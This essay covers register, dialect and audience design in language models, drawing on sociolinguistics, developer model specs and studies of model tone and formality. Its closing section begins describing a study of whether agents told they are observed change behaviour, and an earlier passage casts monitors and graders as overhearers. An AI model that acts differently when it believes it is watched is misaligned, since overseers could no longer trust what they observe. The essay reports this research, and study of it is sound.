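# Register and audience awareness in language models: what they are, how they are measured, and whether they go with norm-following

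## Register, dialect and style, and how a language model acquires them

Register is the way a language changes with the situation in which people use it. Suppose a junior doctor has to explain that a blood test needs repeating because red cells burst in the tube and leaked potassium, which made the reading falsely high. The doctor writes the patient a letter: "We need to take another blood sample from you. Some of the cells in the first one broke open in the tube, so we can't rely on the result. It doesn't mean that anything is wrong." For the consultant, the senior specialist on the ward, the doctor adds a line to the electronic notes: "K 6.4, haemolysed. Repeat before treating." The doctor also texts a friend whose own sample had the same problem: "lab wrecked your blood, sorry, you'll have to go back and get stabbed again". The request is nearly the same each time, but if the wordings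 were swapped, the patient couldn't understand the note, the consultant would lose time reading the letter, and a stranger who received the text message might well complain to the hospital.

In *Register, Genre, and Style*, the linguists Biber and Conrad define a register as a variety of language associated with a particular situation of use, including what people are trying to do in it. "Variety" is the broader term, for any class of texts that share a social or situational trait. To describe a register, an analyst describes the situation, identifies the words and structures that are common in it, and explains why they suit it. Biber and Conrad point out that the situation comes before the language, since people don't start conversations in order to use a lot of pronouns and questions.

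*From Linguistic Events and Restricted Languages to Registers* (Léon, 2007) traces the term "register" to T. B. W. Reid, who observed in 1956 that the same French speaker will talk or write differently in different social situations. The British linguist J. R. Firth had already noticed that a speaker's command of a language can be limited to one such variety. During the Second World War, his students, who were British servicemen, learned the Japanese that pilots used in combat but not how to order a cup of tea in Tokyo.

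### Dialect, genre, style and tone

A dialect is a variety of language associated with a group of speakers, while a register is associated with a kind of situation. Matthiessen, in *Registerial cartography*, cites the short glosses given by M. A. K. Halliday, Firth's pupil, who called dialect variety "according to the user" and register variety "according to use". A doctor from Glasgow may say "wee" to both a patient and a friend because of dialect, but leave verbs out of a note to a consultant because of register. The two are hard to separate in practice because speakers often change dialect when they change register, and because most writing and formal education use one dialect, the standard. Halliday remarked that its status makes people forget it is a dialect. Formality and standardness can still vary independently, since people swear in standard English and ministers have preached in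 Scots.

Biber and Conrad use "genre" to mean the conventional structure of a complete text. "Dear Ms Khan" and "Yours sincerely" are genre features of a letter. Each occurs once, at a fixed point, whereas register features occur throughout a text. They use "style" to mean the habits of taste that distinguish an author or a period, such as a doctor's fondness for semicolons. Tone is the attitude that wording conveys toward the reader or the subject. A hospital's letter to a patient could be warm or curt and still be a hospital letter.

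Linguists don't all separate these terms in the same way. Matthiessen objects that aesthetic preferences also serve a function, which would make style and genre forms of register variation, and many sociolinguists use "style" for any shift in how one person talks. The distinction between dialect and register holds up best and matters most for language models, because answering in the wrong dialect means misjudging or ignoring who someone is, while the wrong register comes from misjudging the situation.

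### Field, tenor and mode

Halliday described situations by three parameters. Field is what is going on, both the activity and its subject matter. The doctor writes about a spoiled blood sample all three times, but explains and reassures in the letter, reports and recommends in the note, and mostly commiserates in the text message. Tenor is who is taking part and how they relate to one another. The patient is a stranger who depends on the doctor's expertise. The consultant outranks the doctor and shares that expertise, so the doctor doesn't need to define "haemolysed" or explain "before treating". The doctor and the friend share a lot of history and have no rank to consider, which is why the doctor jokes about stabbing.

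Mode is the role that language plays in the situation, including the channel. The patient reads the letter alone, perhaps days later, with nobody to ask, so the letter has to address the obvious worry. The consultant glances at the note next to a column of other results. The text message is part of an exchange, so the friend can ask about anything unclear.

Halliday's scheme of field, tenor and mode is easy to grasp but hard to apply precisely. Gracheva (2023), in *Linguistic Variation Across Texts*, collects criticisms from within Halliday's own school, including that the parameters are "umbrella categories" and lack criteria an analyst could check. Biber and Conrad instead use a long checklist: the number of participants, their relative power, the knowledge they share, whether there are onlookers, the channel, the time available for planning and revising, the setting, the purpose and the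 topic. Halliday's three parameters are enough to describe roughly what is wrong with a piece of writing, but an experimenter who wants to vary one feature of a situation and hold the rest constant needs something closer to the checklist.

### Differences of frequency

Very few registers have a word or construction that no other register uses. In Biber and Conrad's example, conversation and news reports both use nouns and pronouns, but conversation has more pronouns and news has more nouns. *Register as a predictor of linguistic variation* (Biber, 2012) took 1,000 that-clauses from each of three registers and counted how often people kept the word "that" ("she agreed that it was late") or dropped it ("she agreed it was late"). They kept it 14% of the time in conversation, 73% in newspapers and 94% in academic prose. A reader can infer almost nothing about the register from one dropped "that"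 but a good deal from fifty in a row, so counting can detect a register even when no single sentence reveals it.

Academic writers keep "that" in the highest percentage of cases, but verbs followed by "that" are more common in newspapers because that-clauses, with or without the word "that", are much rarer in academic prose. Biber spends some pages on the mistake of confusing the percentage with the rate. Anyone who counts features in a model's output has to say which one they mean.

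A large Berlin research programme reached a similar view from a wider range of material. In *Register*, Lüdeling, Szucsich and colleagues (2024) report that register affects every level of language they examined, from phonetics to text layout, and that almost all of its effects are matters of degree. They also found that a single text can contain several registers, as when a teacher interrupts a lesson to tell a story.

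Gracheva measured how much register matters compared with other influences, using 736 texts in which 112 people each wrote or spoke in up to seven registers, including interviews, emails, essays and business memos. The analysis used a method of Biber's that groups countable features into a few scales. Register accounted for 76% to 79% of the variation on three scales and 38% on the fourth, while gender and age accounted for practically none and the individual speaker for at most 1%. This is strong evidence that the same person writes very differently in different situations. The study provides little evidence that dialect is unimportant, because the speakers were all between 19 and 23, which limited any effect of age, and the predictors did not include region or class. Feature counts also don't always match a reader's judgement. Text messages and business memos were statistically indistinguishable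 on the scale running from spoken elaboration to dense information, perhaps because the length of a text affects its score.

### How a model is made

Halliday thought of a language as a system of probabilities and of each register as a resetting of those probabilities. A large language model estimates probabilities of this sort. Given a stretch of text, it assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next. In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model predicts the next token at each point in a body of text trillions of words long. After making predictions, the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the tokens that actually came next would have received higher probabilities.

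A language model can learn registers without labels because the wording of its training text varies with the situation. A model that picks up signs of the situation from the preceding words will predict the next word better than one that doesn't. For example, "sample" is likely to follow "We need to take another blood", while the text that follows "K 6.4," is likely to be quite different and is less likely to be a full sentence. There is some evidence that models learn more than lists of slang. *A Universal Vibe?* (2026) used sparse autoencoders, which split a model's internal activity into separate features, and found a set of features for informal register that several languages share.

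People learn registers partly by exposure and partly by correction. Children learn to converse without lessons, but students have to be told how to write a lab report, and *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) gives the example of tutors, reviewers and editors who hold newcomers to the standards of academic writing. During pretraining, a language model has no one to correct it in this way and learns only from the mixture of text its developers collected. According to *The Deontic Gap* (2026), GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, learned from web scrapes, digitized books, Wikipedia and pages selected by their links. The published training mixture for Meta's Llama is also mostly web text with books added, and developers of later frontier models have largely not disclosed theirs. Hospital ward notes and private messages between friends presumably make up little of any such mixture.

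Pretraining produces a base model, which only continues text. Given "Tell the patient that the test needs repeating", it may continue with a second instruction, as though the text came from a training manual. Post-training turns the model into an assistant, usually through some combination of three methods.

In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect example requests with good replies, and the model trains on those replies by the same next-word prediction as before. The model learns to produce whatever register the replies are in. In preference optimization, people or other models compare two replies to the same request, and training makes the preferred reply more probable and the other less probable. Raters can prefer a reply for its wording as well as its content, and they are seldom the people the text was meant for. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own attempts, a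 scoring procedure grades them, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. The grader may be a second model that has learned human preferences, in which case the method overlaps with preference optimization. It may also be a simple check on whether a program runs or a sum is correct, in which case the wording of the answer matters only if it affects the score.

A training stage doesn't always use the kind of text typical of it. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, has trained Claude on machine-written stories and documents that are more like pretraining text than chat demonstrations, and reports that the improvement in the model's conduct lasted through later reinforcement learning.

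A system prompt can also influence a model after training. This is a block of standing instructions that a company building a product on the model usually places before the user's text. It changes only the text from which the model predicts, not the model's internal numbers. It can describe the readers and the setting ("you are writing to hospital patients"), and it also has a register of its own. *Imperative Interference* (2026) distinguishes system prompts that give commands from those that state facts. It found that the same content had different effects in different languages, and attributes this to differences in the force of the imperative.

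### Many registers and few cues

The doctor knew the field, tenor and mode before writing, but a model has to infer them from the text it is given, which is often brief. If a user types "write a message saying the blood test needs repeating", the request gives the topic and roughly the purpose. It leaves out most of Biber and Conrad's checklist: who will read the message, their relationship to the sender, what they already know, and whether they will read it on paper or on a phone. The reader may not be the user, and the chat is a different situation from the one the message is meant for, so a casual request may well call for a serious letter.

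Suppose the text so far makes conversation and academic prose equally likely, and a that-clause is about to begin. On Biber's figures, the word "that" appears in 14% of such clauses in conversation and 94% in academic prose, so the best prediction is 54%, which is typical of neither register. (Biber objects to grammars that describe English on average for the same reason.) This uncertainty doesn't last long, because each word the model produces becomes part of the text from which it predicts the next, and a contraction in the first line makes the rest more likely to be conversational. If the prompt gives no indication of register, the first line depends on the balance of registers in the training text and the habits added by post-training.

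Those habits seem to lean formal. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) found that answers to prompts that named no setting scored close to news writing and schoolwork on measures of formality. Adding more cues does not always fix this. *Do Large Language Models Adapt to Language Variation across Socioeconomic Status?* (2026) compared models' writing with that of communities on Reddit and YouTube, and found that the models could shift their style to some extent but generally struggled to match the communities' level of formality.

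## What makes a way of speaking appropriate

A language model can write grammatically and still miss a community's level of formality. The anthropologist and linguist Dell Hymes distinguished between grammatical and appropriate speech in the 1960s, in reply to Noam Chomsky, who treated a speaker's competence as knowledge of a language's grammar. Hymes pointed out that children also learn when to speak, when to keep quiet, what to talk about with whom, and how. He called this wider knowledge communicative competence and proposed four questions to ask of any utterance: whether the grammar allows it, whether people can process it, whether it suits the context, and whether anyone actually says it.

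"Your specimen exhibited haemolysis in vitro" is grammatical but unsuitable if the reader is a worried patient. Whether wording suits its context is easy to confuse with whether people actually use it. Hospitals don't open letters with "Greetings, Ms Khan", although it would be grammatical, easy to read and reasonably polite. They do send patients letters full of abbreviations, but that doesn't make the abbreviations suitable.

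Duncan (2024), in *Does ChatGPT have sociolinguistic competence?*, found that a model can have one of these kinds of knowledge without the other. Duncan had ChatGPT generate "sociolinguistic interviews", the conversations that linguists record to study everyday speech, and examined seven grammatical features. ChatGPT hardly varied at all where prescriptive grammar counts one variant as a mistake. It dropped the word "that" about as often as people do, and the surrounding sentence influenced the choice as it should, but the choice did not respond properly to factors outside the sentence, such as who is speaking. Duncan attributes these results to bias in both the training data and the human ratings used in post-training. The ChatGPT in the study is several generations old, so the result is better evidence that such a gap can exist than of how large it is now.

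### How people tell what is appropriate

Hymes's term names an ability but doesn't explain how people exercise it so quickly, or why they mind when somebody lacks it. In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) offer an explanation that draws on language models. They suppose that every person has something like a large language model in the brain and acts by predicting what comes next. The prediction answers a question from James March and Johan Olsen, who studied institutions: "what does a person such as I do in a situation such as this?" Leibo and colleagues don't claim that people literally ask themselves this. The junior doctor at the computer recognizes a situation (a result that a busy consultant will glance at) and a role (the most junior person on the team), so the kind of note that junior doctors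 write comes to mind.

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026) describe the mechanism in more detail in *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*. A person observes something, and the observation calls up relevant memories. Together these make up a context, z. The person's network, p, gives each possible action a probability in that context, and the action, a, is a draw from those probabilities, written a ~ p(· | z). In their example, Alice sees an apple and a banana, remembers that she likes apples, and eats the apple. If she also remembers that her friend Bob asked her to save it for him, she probably eats the banana. If the banana is replaced by a plate, she needs no memory to keep her from eating the plate, because her network already makes that very improbable. Similarly, the doctor may have to remember that one consultant hates abbreviations, but needs no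 reminder not to joke about stabbing in a letter to a stranger.

Approval and disapproval keep norms in place. Leibo and colleagues define a convention as behaviour that people reproduce because of the weight of precedent, and a sanction as anything people say or do that conveys approval or disapproval, from a prison sentence to a frown. Behaviour is normative when a convention of sanctioning, shared by people who are mostly strangers, encourages it or discourages the alternative. In this theory, sanctions serve more to inform than to punish, and much of the information reaches people other than the offender. A junior doctor who hears two consultants in the canteen complaining about a colleague's rambling notes learns how to write notes without being reprimanded. Families and friends work out their own standards from their history together, which is why the doctor can be rude in a text message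 to them.

A language model could presumably pick up norms the same way, since web text includes plenty of complaints about condescending letters and curt emails. But Leibo and colleagues argue for their theory mainly on the ground that it is simpler than its chief rival, rational-choice theory. In that theory, people choose whatever has the highest expected value for them, and someone has to specify those values in advance. Pattern completion doesn't require those values. Leibo and colleagues also say their analysis "treats humans like AIs and AIs like humans". Their theory therefore provides convenient terms for discussing language models, but it can't be evidence that models learn norms as people do, because it assumes the resemblance.

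### Norms that people can and can't put into words

Leibo and colleagues distinguish explicit norms, which people can state as rules, from implicit norms, which they can't. Laws and proverbs are explicit. The norm for how close to stand in conversation is implicit, because people who share a culture agree about who is standing too close but can't give a rule that covers the cases. An explicit norm affects behaviour only when somebody calls it to mind, whereas an implicit norm works through the network itself, without attention. Enough repetition can turn an explicit norm into an implicit one.

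Register includes both stated rules and patterns that people follow without a stated rule. Schools teach that "Dear Ms Khan" goes with "Yours sincerely", and a hospital may have a style guide that forbids abbreviations in letters to patients. But no rule tells journalists how often to keep the word "that" where it could be omitted, and few people could guess how often they do. Most register features are matters of frequency, which makes them harder to state as rules than the opening and closing of a letter. Leibo and colleagues give using a formal tone with superiors as an example of an expectation that people learn. This expectation is easy to state, but stating it helps only people who already know what formal English sounds like.

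In Leibo and colleagues' theory, an explicit norm resembles text in a prompt, and an implicit norm resembles the internal numbers that training has adjusted. They think implicit norms usually override explicit ones when the two conflict. They compare this with AI developers' experience that changing those numbers secures a behaviour more reliably than asking for it in a prompt. If they are right, the instruction "write warmly to patients" in a system prompt can select a register the model can already use, but will not easily override a habit from post-training.

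### Why register might be part of good behaviour

The argument that attention to register is part of behaving well, alongside much more important things, has four premises: settings have conventions of wording; breaking those conventions makes things worse for the reader or the task; a well-behaved model takes such effects into account; and people can detect the breaches, at least well enough to train and test for them. A developer who rejects this argument could treat register as polish, which makes a model pleasanter to use but has no bearing on whether it behaves well.

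Gracheva's results leave little doubt that wording varies with the setting, but convention may not explain all of this variation. Leibo and colleagues stress how arbitrary norms are, such as shaking hands or wearing black at funerals, whereas Biber and Conrad explain the features of a register by how well they suit its situation. Both descriptions fit the junior doctor. "Yours sincerely" could have been some other phrase, but a note for somebody with forty results to read would probably be short in any hospital.

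The doctor's case is also an easy one because people have been writing to patients for a long time, whereas no settled convention exists for how an AI should talk. Leibo and colleagues observe that people disagree about what is appropriate for a chatbot, and the same person will want different things from a comedy-writing assistant and a search engine. It is unclear what "a person such as I" would mean for a chatbot, which may be standing in for a colleague, a reference book or a shop assistant. This is a good objection to applying the argument to a model's own conversational voice. It is weaker for the letters, reports and messages that people ask models to draft, because one person sends those to another in a setting whose conventions predate chatbots.

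The harm done by breaking a convention depends on whether the convention served a practical purpose. A patient who receives "K 6.4, haemolysed" may not realize that another test is necessary. If the letter merely ends with "Cheers", the patient loses nothing but may think less of the doctor, because, as Leibo and colleagues note, people treat a departure from established practice as a mistake and hold it against whoever made it. When a model drafts the letter, the blame usually falls on the user who signs it, who may not have noticed anything wrong. Many breaches are trivial, but the argument requires only that some of them matter.

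Following a convention can also have drawbacks, often for people who had no say in it. A tenancy agreement in legal English is hard for many tenants to understand, and the expectation of standard English in job applications counts against people who grew up speaking something else. Leibo and colleagues grant that entrenched power sustains some norms and that some do material harm. The argument can answer part of this objection, because it requires a model to weigh drawbacks such as the tenants' confusion. A model writing to tenants can use plain English and keep only the legal terms that matter.

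The job application is a harder case, because the applicant wants the job and would lose by defying the convention alone. One person's defiance also changes almost nothing, since on Leibo and colleagues' account a norm depends on the precedents of a whole population. But a model that drafts letters for millions of people adds a great many precedents, so the way it writes could strengthen or weaken a convention more than any single writer could. The developer's choice of default register may therefore affect, to some extent, how everyone is expected to write.

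A model should take account of these downsides even when nobody has mentioned them, mainly because the people it works for would want it to. Leibo and colleagues cite a 2016 paper on AI safety in which a cleaning robot has to throw away stray sweet wrappers but not stray phones. Researchers then expected such common-sense constraints to be very hard to specify, but a language model already has the information that phones are more likely to belong to somebody. Wording is often subject to constraints of this kind. A good assistant asked for a message about a repeat blood test wouldn't need to be told not to frighten the patient.

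A language model is first trained to predict typical text, but what people typically write is an imperfect guide to what they would want. For example, the usual reply in an angry comment thread is an insult, and the usual clinic letter may well be harder to read than it should be. Hymes asked separately what suits a context and what people say in it, and Leibo and colleagues define norms by what people approve of, so neither account treats common speech as appropriate just because it is common. Approval isn't enough to make speech appropriate either, since a community can approve of mocking newcomers. A well-behaved model would treat a convention as evidence of what readers expect, and depart from it when accuracy or fairness to the reader requires it. Register is therefore one consideration among several, and training a model in it may or may not improve the rest of its conduct.

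### Kinds of register failure

A mismatch is wording that belongs to a different situation, such as the consultant's note in the patient's envelope. A reader can recognize it from a single text. Too little adaptation means the wording changes less than the situation or the speaker does, which a reader can see only by comparing several texts. In Duncan's interviews, the overall rate at which ChatGPT dropped "that" looked natural, but the rate failed to vary.

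Too much adaptation produces caricature. Suppose a user from Glasgow writes "could you have a wee look at this letter?" and the model answers "Och aye, nae bother at all, pal, let's hae a wee keek!" Each of those words is real Scots, but hardly anyone uses so many of them at once, and the user could reasonably feel mocked.

Imposition means replying in a dialect or style that the user neither used nor asked for. If a user writes in standard English and merely mentions living in Glasgow, a reply in Scots is an imposition, even if the Scots is natural, because the model has guessed the dialect from where the user lives. Whether a model should answer in a dialect that the user does write in is a separate question. A judge has to see what the user wrote as well as the reply to recognize an imposition.

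A model can also carry the format of one setting into another. For example, if someone asks for a condolence note to a colleague whose father has died, the model might write one with a bold heading and three bullet points. Even if each line is tactful, the format is better suited to a meeting summary. This is also a mismatch, but it deserves its own name because the layout can be wrong even when the wording is fine.

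Breunig (2026), in *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt*, compares the system prompts of two successive versions of Claude, taking the newer one from a repository of leaked prompts. In the newer prompt, Anthropic tells Claude to use no formatting in friendly, personal or emotional chats, explaining that any formatting makes a conversation sound more formal and professional. The older prompt was stricter about reports and technical documents, where it banned bullet points unless the user asked for a list. Both prompts forbid bullet points when Claude declines a task, to soften the refusal.

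### What developers have written about tone

The Model Spec sets out how OpenAI's models should behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls it a "formal framework for model behavior". OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* describes sections on tone and format in an earlier version. The section "Be approachable" set a warm, empathetic and helpful default conversational style and explained how that style could change. Another, "Use appropriate style", gave defaults for formatting and delivery, including bullet points, code snippets and voice conversations.

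OpenAI removed most of the detailed style guidance from the 29 October 2026 version of its Model Spec. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains the wider revision by saying that models increasingly need good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. The new version rests on five values: staying faithful to what people intend, minimising harm, being honest and open, supporting people's ability to decide for themselves, and acting with care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that care includes following relevant social and professional norms, and that OpenAI added a subsection on considering context carefully. In Leibo and colleagues' terms, OpenAI has deleted many explicit norms of style and now relies more on the implicit ones its models have learned.

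*OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports, from the company's list of changes, that OpenAI also wants style to depend more on users' preferences. This works well when the user is the reader, but the user's taste can conflict with the reader's needs when the text is for somebody else. A user who likes bullet points in every answer still shouldn't get them in a condolence note.

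The new guidance on context may help here. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts and summarizes the guidance as telling models to adjust to what they know about a user without overgeneralizing, overriding the details of the request or giving away private information. A model that followed this advice would not write a chatty letter to a landlord just because its user had been chatty all week. The Spec also ranks its principles by how easily they can be overridden. Guidelines, the lowest rank, are weak defaults that a model can set aside without an explicit request, while setting aside a user-level principle takes an explicit instruction from the user. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) states that personalization should never override anything above the rank of guideline.

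Sometimes the user wants the wrong register. OpenAI's example is an angry email that the user may later regret sending. The model can raise that possibility, but it should not treat its prediction of regret as the user's decision.

Mowshowitz objects that some of the passages OpenAI deleted as style guidance, on kindness, curiosity and loving humanity, were never about style. The condolence note suggests why it is hard to say what counts as style, since its warmth is both a feature of the wording and the reason for writing it. The Spec records what OpenAI wants, but Cornelißen quotes the company's caution that models in production "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

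In Claude's constitution, Anthropic describes the values and character it wants Claude to have. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's rules of action, and thinks the October revision widened the difference. In the January 2026 version of the constitution, Anthropic asks Claude to attend to the unstated standards for a reply as well as the literal request. It also says Claude can adapt its tone and style to the setting, like an actor, while its underlying values and personality stay the same.

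## Audience design: whom a text is for

For a doctorate on the language of radio news in Auckland, the linguist Allan Bell studied four newsreaders who each worked for two stations that belonged to the same public broadcaster and shared its studios. He counted how often they voiced the "t" between vowels, which makes "writer" sound like "rider" and strikes New Zealanders as informal and rather American. Bell recounts in *The Guidebook to Sociolinguistics* that all four shifted considerably and consistently, using the informal "t" more on the local community station than on National Radio, whose listeners had higher social status.

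The programme type, mix of topics and studio were the same, so the listeners were the most likely explanation. In 1984 Bell proposed the theory of audience design, which holds that people shift their style mainly in response to their listeners. The newsreaders' speech doesn't quite prove this. The linguist Nikolas Coupland objected to arguing by elimination, and the newsreaders could, for instance, have been following each station's house style. But a station presumably chooses a house style to suit its listeners, and the pattern extended beyond these two stations. Bell reports in *Leaving Home* that the higher the status of a New Zealand station's audience, the closer its language came to the BBC's. Listeners' status wasn't the only influence, though, since some youth music stations leaned towards American pronunciation instead.

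Bell argued against William Labov, who had explained style by how much attention people pay to their own speech. *A Brief History of Style, and its Contribution to 21st-century Sociolinguistic Theory* (Bell, 2016) dates this account to 1966. Labov thought people speak most carefully when they monitor themselves, so an interviewer who wants everyday speech has to distract them. His best-known method was to ask people whether they had ever nearly died. One eighteen-year-old New Yorker, training to go to sea, slipped from careful English into "hangin'" and "nuttin'" while describing hanging from a masthead.

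Bell objects that people can pay attention to any style, not only the prestigious ones. A man on the island of Ocracoke, North Carolina, who performs the local accent ("hoi toide" for "high tide") is paying close attention to his speech and sounds less standard as a result. Labov's account is also hard to apply to a language model, which does much the same computation for a word of slang as for a word of legal English. (The mechanism called attention in many language models is unrelated to Labov's use of the term.) Bell's account is easier to apply because it requires only some indication of who the audience is, which a prompt can supply.

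Writers adjust to their audience too, even when they can't see it. Shoemark, Kirby and Goldwater (2017), in *Topic and audience effects on distinctively Scottish vocabulary usage in Twitter data*, studied 50 word choices, such as "fitba" or "football". A tweet with a hashtag can reach strangers who follow the topic, while one that begins with a username mostly reaches that user and the followers they share with the writer. Among about 10,000 people who had tagged tweets with a location in Scotland, Scottish forms were rarest in tweets with hashtags and became more common as the likely audience shrank, even after the analysis controlled for topic. The effect was weaker and less regular among people who had used hashtags about the 2014 independence referendum.

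Scottish forms were rare in both groups. People who had tagged a Scottish location chose them 2.3% of the time, and the referendum group chose them 0.8% of the time, even after Shoemark and colleagues had excluded people who seemed never to use them. A model that answers a Glaswegian with Scots in every phrase therefore uses far more Scots than most of these people do, at least on Twitter.

### Four kinds of listener

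Bell sorted listeners by whether the speaker knows they are there, whether they are accepted as part of the conversation, and whether the speaker is talking to them.

| Role | Known | Accepted | Addressed | When a doctor explains a result on a ward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addressee | Yes | Yes | Yes | The patient |
| Auditor | Yes | Yes | No | The patient's daughter, sitting by the bed |
| Overhearer | Yes | No | No | The man in the next bed |
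| Eavesdropper | No | No | No | A visitor behind the curtain |

The theory predicts that the addressee influences style most and that the influence weakens down the list. An eavesdropper should have no influence, since the speaker doesn't know about them. In one study that Bell cites, a speaker of Hawaiian creole shifted markedly towards standard English when talking to the researcher, but only half as much when the researcher was present but not being addressed. *Multimodal Conversation Structure Understanding* (2025) found something similar in dialogue from shows. Characters used more polite and performative language when other people were listening, and more first-person talk and insults such as "idiot" in private.

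People can also change style to change the situation, which Bell calls an initiative shift. If a manager stops joking with an employee and says, "I need to discuss your attendance with you," the chat has become a disciplinary meeting. This works only because both already associate that wording with such meetings. Bell first treated initiative shifts as secondary, but later came to think that whenever people speak, they both respond to their listeners and position themselves. A model can presumably make such a shift by accident, for example by answering a friendly question about a sore knee with a report that has headings.

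### A language model's audiences

Jones, in *Auditor Design and Digital Surveillance*, asks how far roles of this kind fit digital settings, where absent participants, some of them not human, may affect what people say. The same question applies to chatbots. The user is normally the addressee of a chatbot's reply. The role of the operator, the company that built the product and wrote the system prompt, is less clear. If the prompt mentions that staff review the conversations, the operator is an auditor. Otherwise it is more like Bell's broadcaster, which decided who the newsreaders would be talking to but wasn't the audience for the news.

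When a user asks a model for an email, the addressee of the email is its recipient, who takes no part in the chat. A single reply may therefore contain an email for the recipient and comments for the user. When several AI agents work together, the addressee of a message may be another model, while a person who checks the log is an auditor. Terse messages full of file names may suit the other agent, but not a person trying to work out from the log what went wrong.

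An automated monitor is an overhearer if the prompt mentions or otherwise reveals it, and an eavesdropper if not. A grader used in training fits Bell's scheme less well, because the grader's scores can influence the model's style even if the model has no information about the grader.

### One request, two readers

Suppose a user types: "airline's lost my bag AGAIN, 6 days now & they keep fobbing me off. can u write a complaint". The user is cross and in a hurry, so the part of the reply addressed to them could be as short as "That's infuriating, sorry. Here's a draft. Put your booking reference at the top." The complaint will go to a stranger who handles dozens of them, and perhaps later to an ombudsman who knows nothing about the case. It might read: "Six days after my flight landed, you still have not told me where my suitcase is. This is not the first time you have lost my luggage. Please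 let me know by Friday when I will get it back."

The user's spelling and abbreviations are good evidence of how to talk to the user, but poor evidence of how to write to the airline. The message to the airline still needs the user's facts, so "AGAIN" becomes a sentence about earlier losses, and "fobbing me off" becomes a description of the specific failure it refers to. A model could use the wrong register for either reader, by sending the airline a rant or by telling the user, "Please find below the requested correspondence."

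The complaint also has to sound like something the user could have written, because the user will sign it. "I am writing to express my profound disappointment" is a conventional opening, but it delays the request and tones down the anger. How cold or angry the complaint should be is partly the user's decision, and a model can offer that choice only if it can write in more than one tone.

### Writing on somebody else's behalf

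Nguyen, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Moral Mazes in the Era of LLMs*, found that models' range of tone was narrow. They built a game in which the player, a human resources officer at a fictional company, has to resolve five awkward situations by email. In one, a valued new engineer asks for a private office, which company policy reserves for managers, and the player has to refuse without discouraging him. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, played the recipients and judged whether each email had achieved its goal. Another model rated the empathy and formality of more than 600 emails by people and models on scales from 1 to 7, and human annotators agreed well with its scores.

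The models' emails were mostly formal and empathetic, while people's varied much more. When models rewrote people's emails, they made them more formal and empathetic. The researchers then asked one model, a version of Qwen 3, to rewrite emails so that they scored 1 for both qualities. It failed until they showed it examples written by people. They also measured perplexity, which is higher when a text is less predictable to a model. The model's perplexity was about 2.5 on its own attempts at curt, casual emails but 39 on people's. With examples, its perplexity on people's emails fell only to 11.

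The formal, empathetic style did well in the game. People passed 23.5% of the time, while the two best models, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2, passed 48% and 54%. People's emails often did better still after a model rewrote them. These pass rates are weak evidence that the emails would work on real colleagues, because a model both played the recipients and judged the results. Some of the curtness in people's emails also seems to have come from annoyance at repeatedly failing the same level. The difference in range is more convincing. It matters for the lost suitcase because, as Nguyen and colleagues point out, a customer dealing with an unhelpful bureaucracy may get nowhere without very strong wording.

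Editing can also remove signs of the writer from a text. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and gave 55 of them access to a model. About half of those 55 used it to generate much of the text. These heavy users' essays had 50% fewer pronouns, 14% more nouns and 33% more adjectives than essays by people without a model. Impersonal prose replaced arguments from personal experience. The heavy users said the essays sounded less like them, but were about as satisfied as everyone else.

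People chose how much to use the model, so the heavy users might have written impersonally anyway. A second experiment avoids this problem. Abdulhai and colleagues took 86 student essays on self-driving cars, written in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. An expert had commented on each draft, and the students had then revised it. Three models received the same drafts and comments. The students' revisions typically changed the frequency of any part of speech by less than 5%. The models cut pronouns by 40% to 60% when asked for a general revision, and still by 31% to 56% when asked for only minimal edits.

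The students were writing for the opinion page of a local newspaper, where readers expect a person with a point of view. One student wrote that self-driving cars might seem like a "futuristic fabrication from Back to the Future". A model's expanded version replaced the film reference with a "relentless pursuit of technological advancement". That wording would suit a company report better, so the revision lost the student's voice and also seems to have misjudged the readers.

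### Novices and experts

A writer also has to judge what the reader already knows. In *ELI-Why*, Joshi, He and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can do this when the prompt states the reader's education. They collected 13,392 questions such as "Why do leaves change color in the fall?" and had models answer each one for readers whose education had ended at elementary school, high school or graduate school. For 400 of the questions, participants read GPT-4's explanations and guessed the intended reader's education level, with three people judging each explanation.

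The majority guess matched the intended level of GPT-4's explanations about half the time, compared with a third by chance. Participants thought most of the explanations were for high-school readers. For comparison, the researchers searched the web for explanations at each level for 40 questions. They used research papers for the graduate level and a Reddit forum devoted to simple explanations for the lowest level. Participants matched 79% of the web explanations correctly. In a second study, people judged explanations against their own needs and found GPT-4's 20% less suitable on average than those from the web.

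The GPT-4 version in the human studies dates from 2023, so the 50% figure probably understates what current models can do. The prompt also ruled out greetings and ornamental words, because GPT-4 tended to mention playgrounds and "other kids" in its simplest answers. This made the test of explanation fairer but removed some of the cues a reader would normally have. The intended readers at every level were adults, so the experiment didn't test explanations written for children.

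*The Biased Oracle* (2025) found similarly limited adjustment in medicine. GPT and Claude models simplified their explanations of diagnoses for less educated patients, but the text stayed at roughly the level of American grades 9 to 13 (the start of high school to the first year of college), which is above the level recommended for public health material.

Both studies relied partly on readability formulas, which don't measure whether a particular reader will understand a text. The Flesch-Kincaid grade, for example, is 0.39 times the average number of words per sentence, plus 11.8 times the average number of syllables per word, minus 15.59. "K high. Cells burst. Bleed him now" has seven one-syllable words in three sentences, so its grade is about −2.9, well below first-grade level. A consultant would understand it at once, but the first part would probably confuse a patient and the last part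 would probably alarm them.

### When the agents are told that someone is watching

Labov described an observer's paradox, in which linguists want to know how people talk when unobserved but can find out only by observing them. Covas and Hidalgo Toledo (2026), in *AI Knows When It's Being Watched*, looked for a similar effect in models. In each of 100 sessions, four agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.2 debated for ten rounds whether AI has consciousness. The five conditions, with 20 sessions each, differed only in what the system prompt told the agents about observers.

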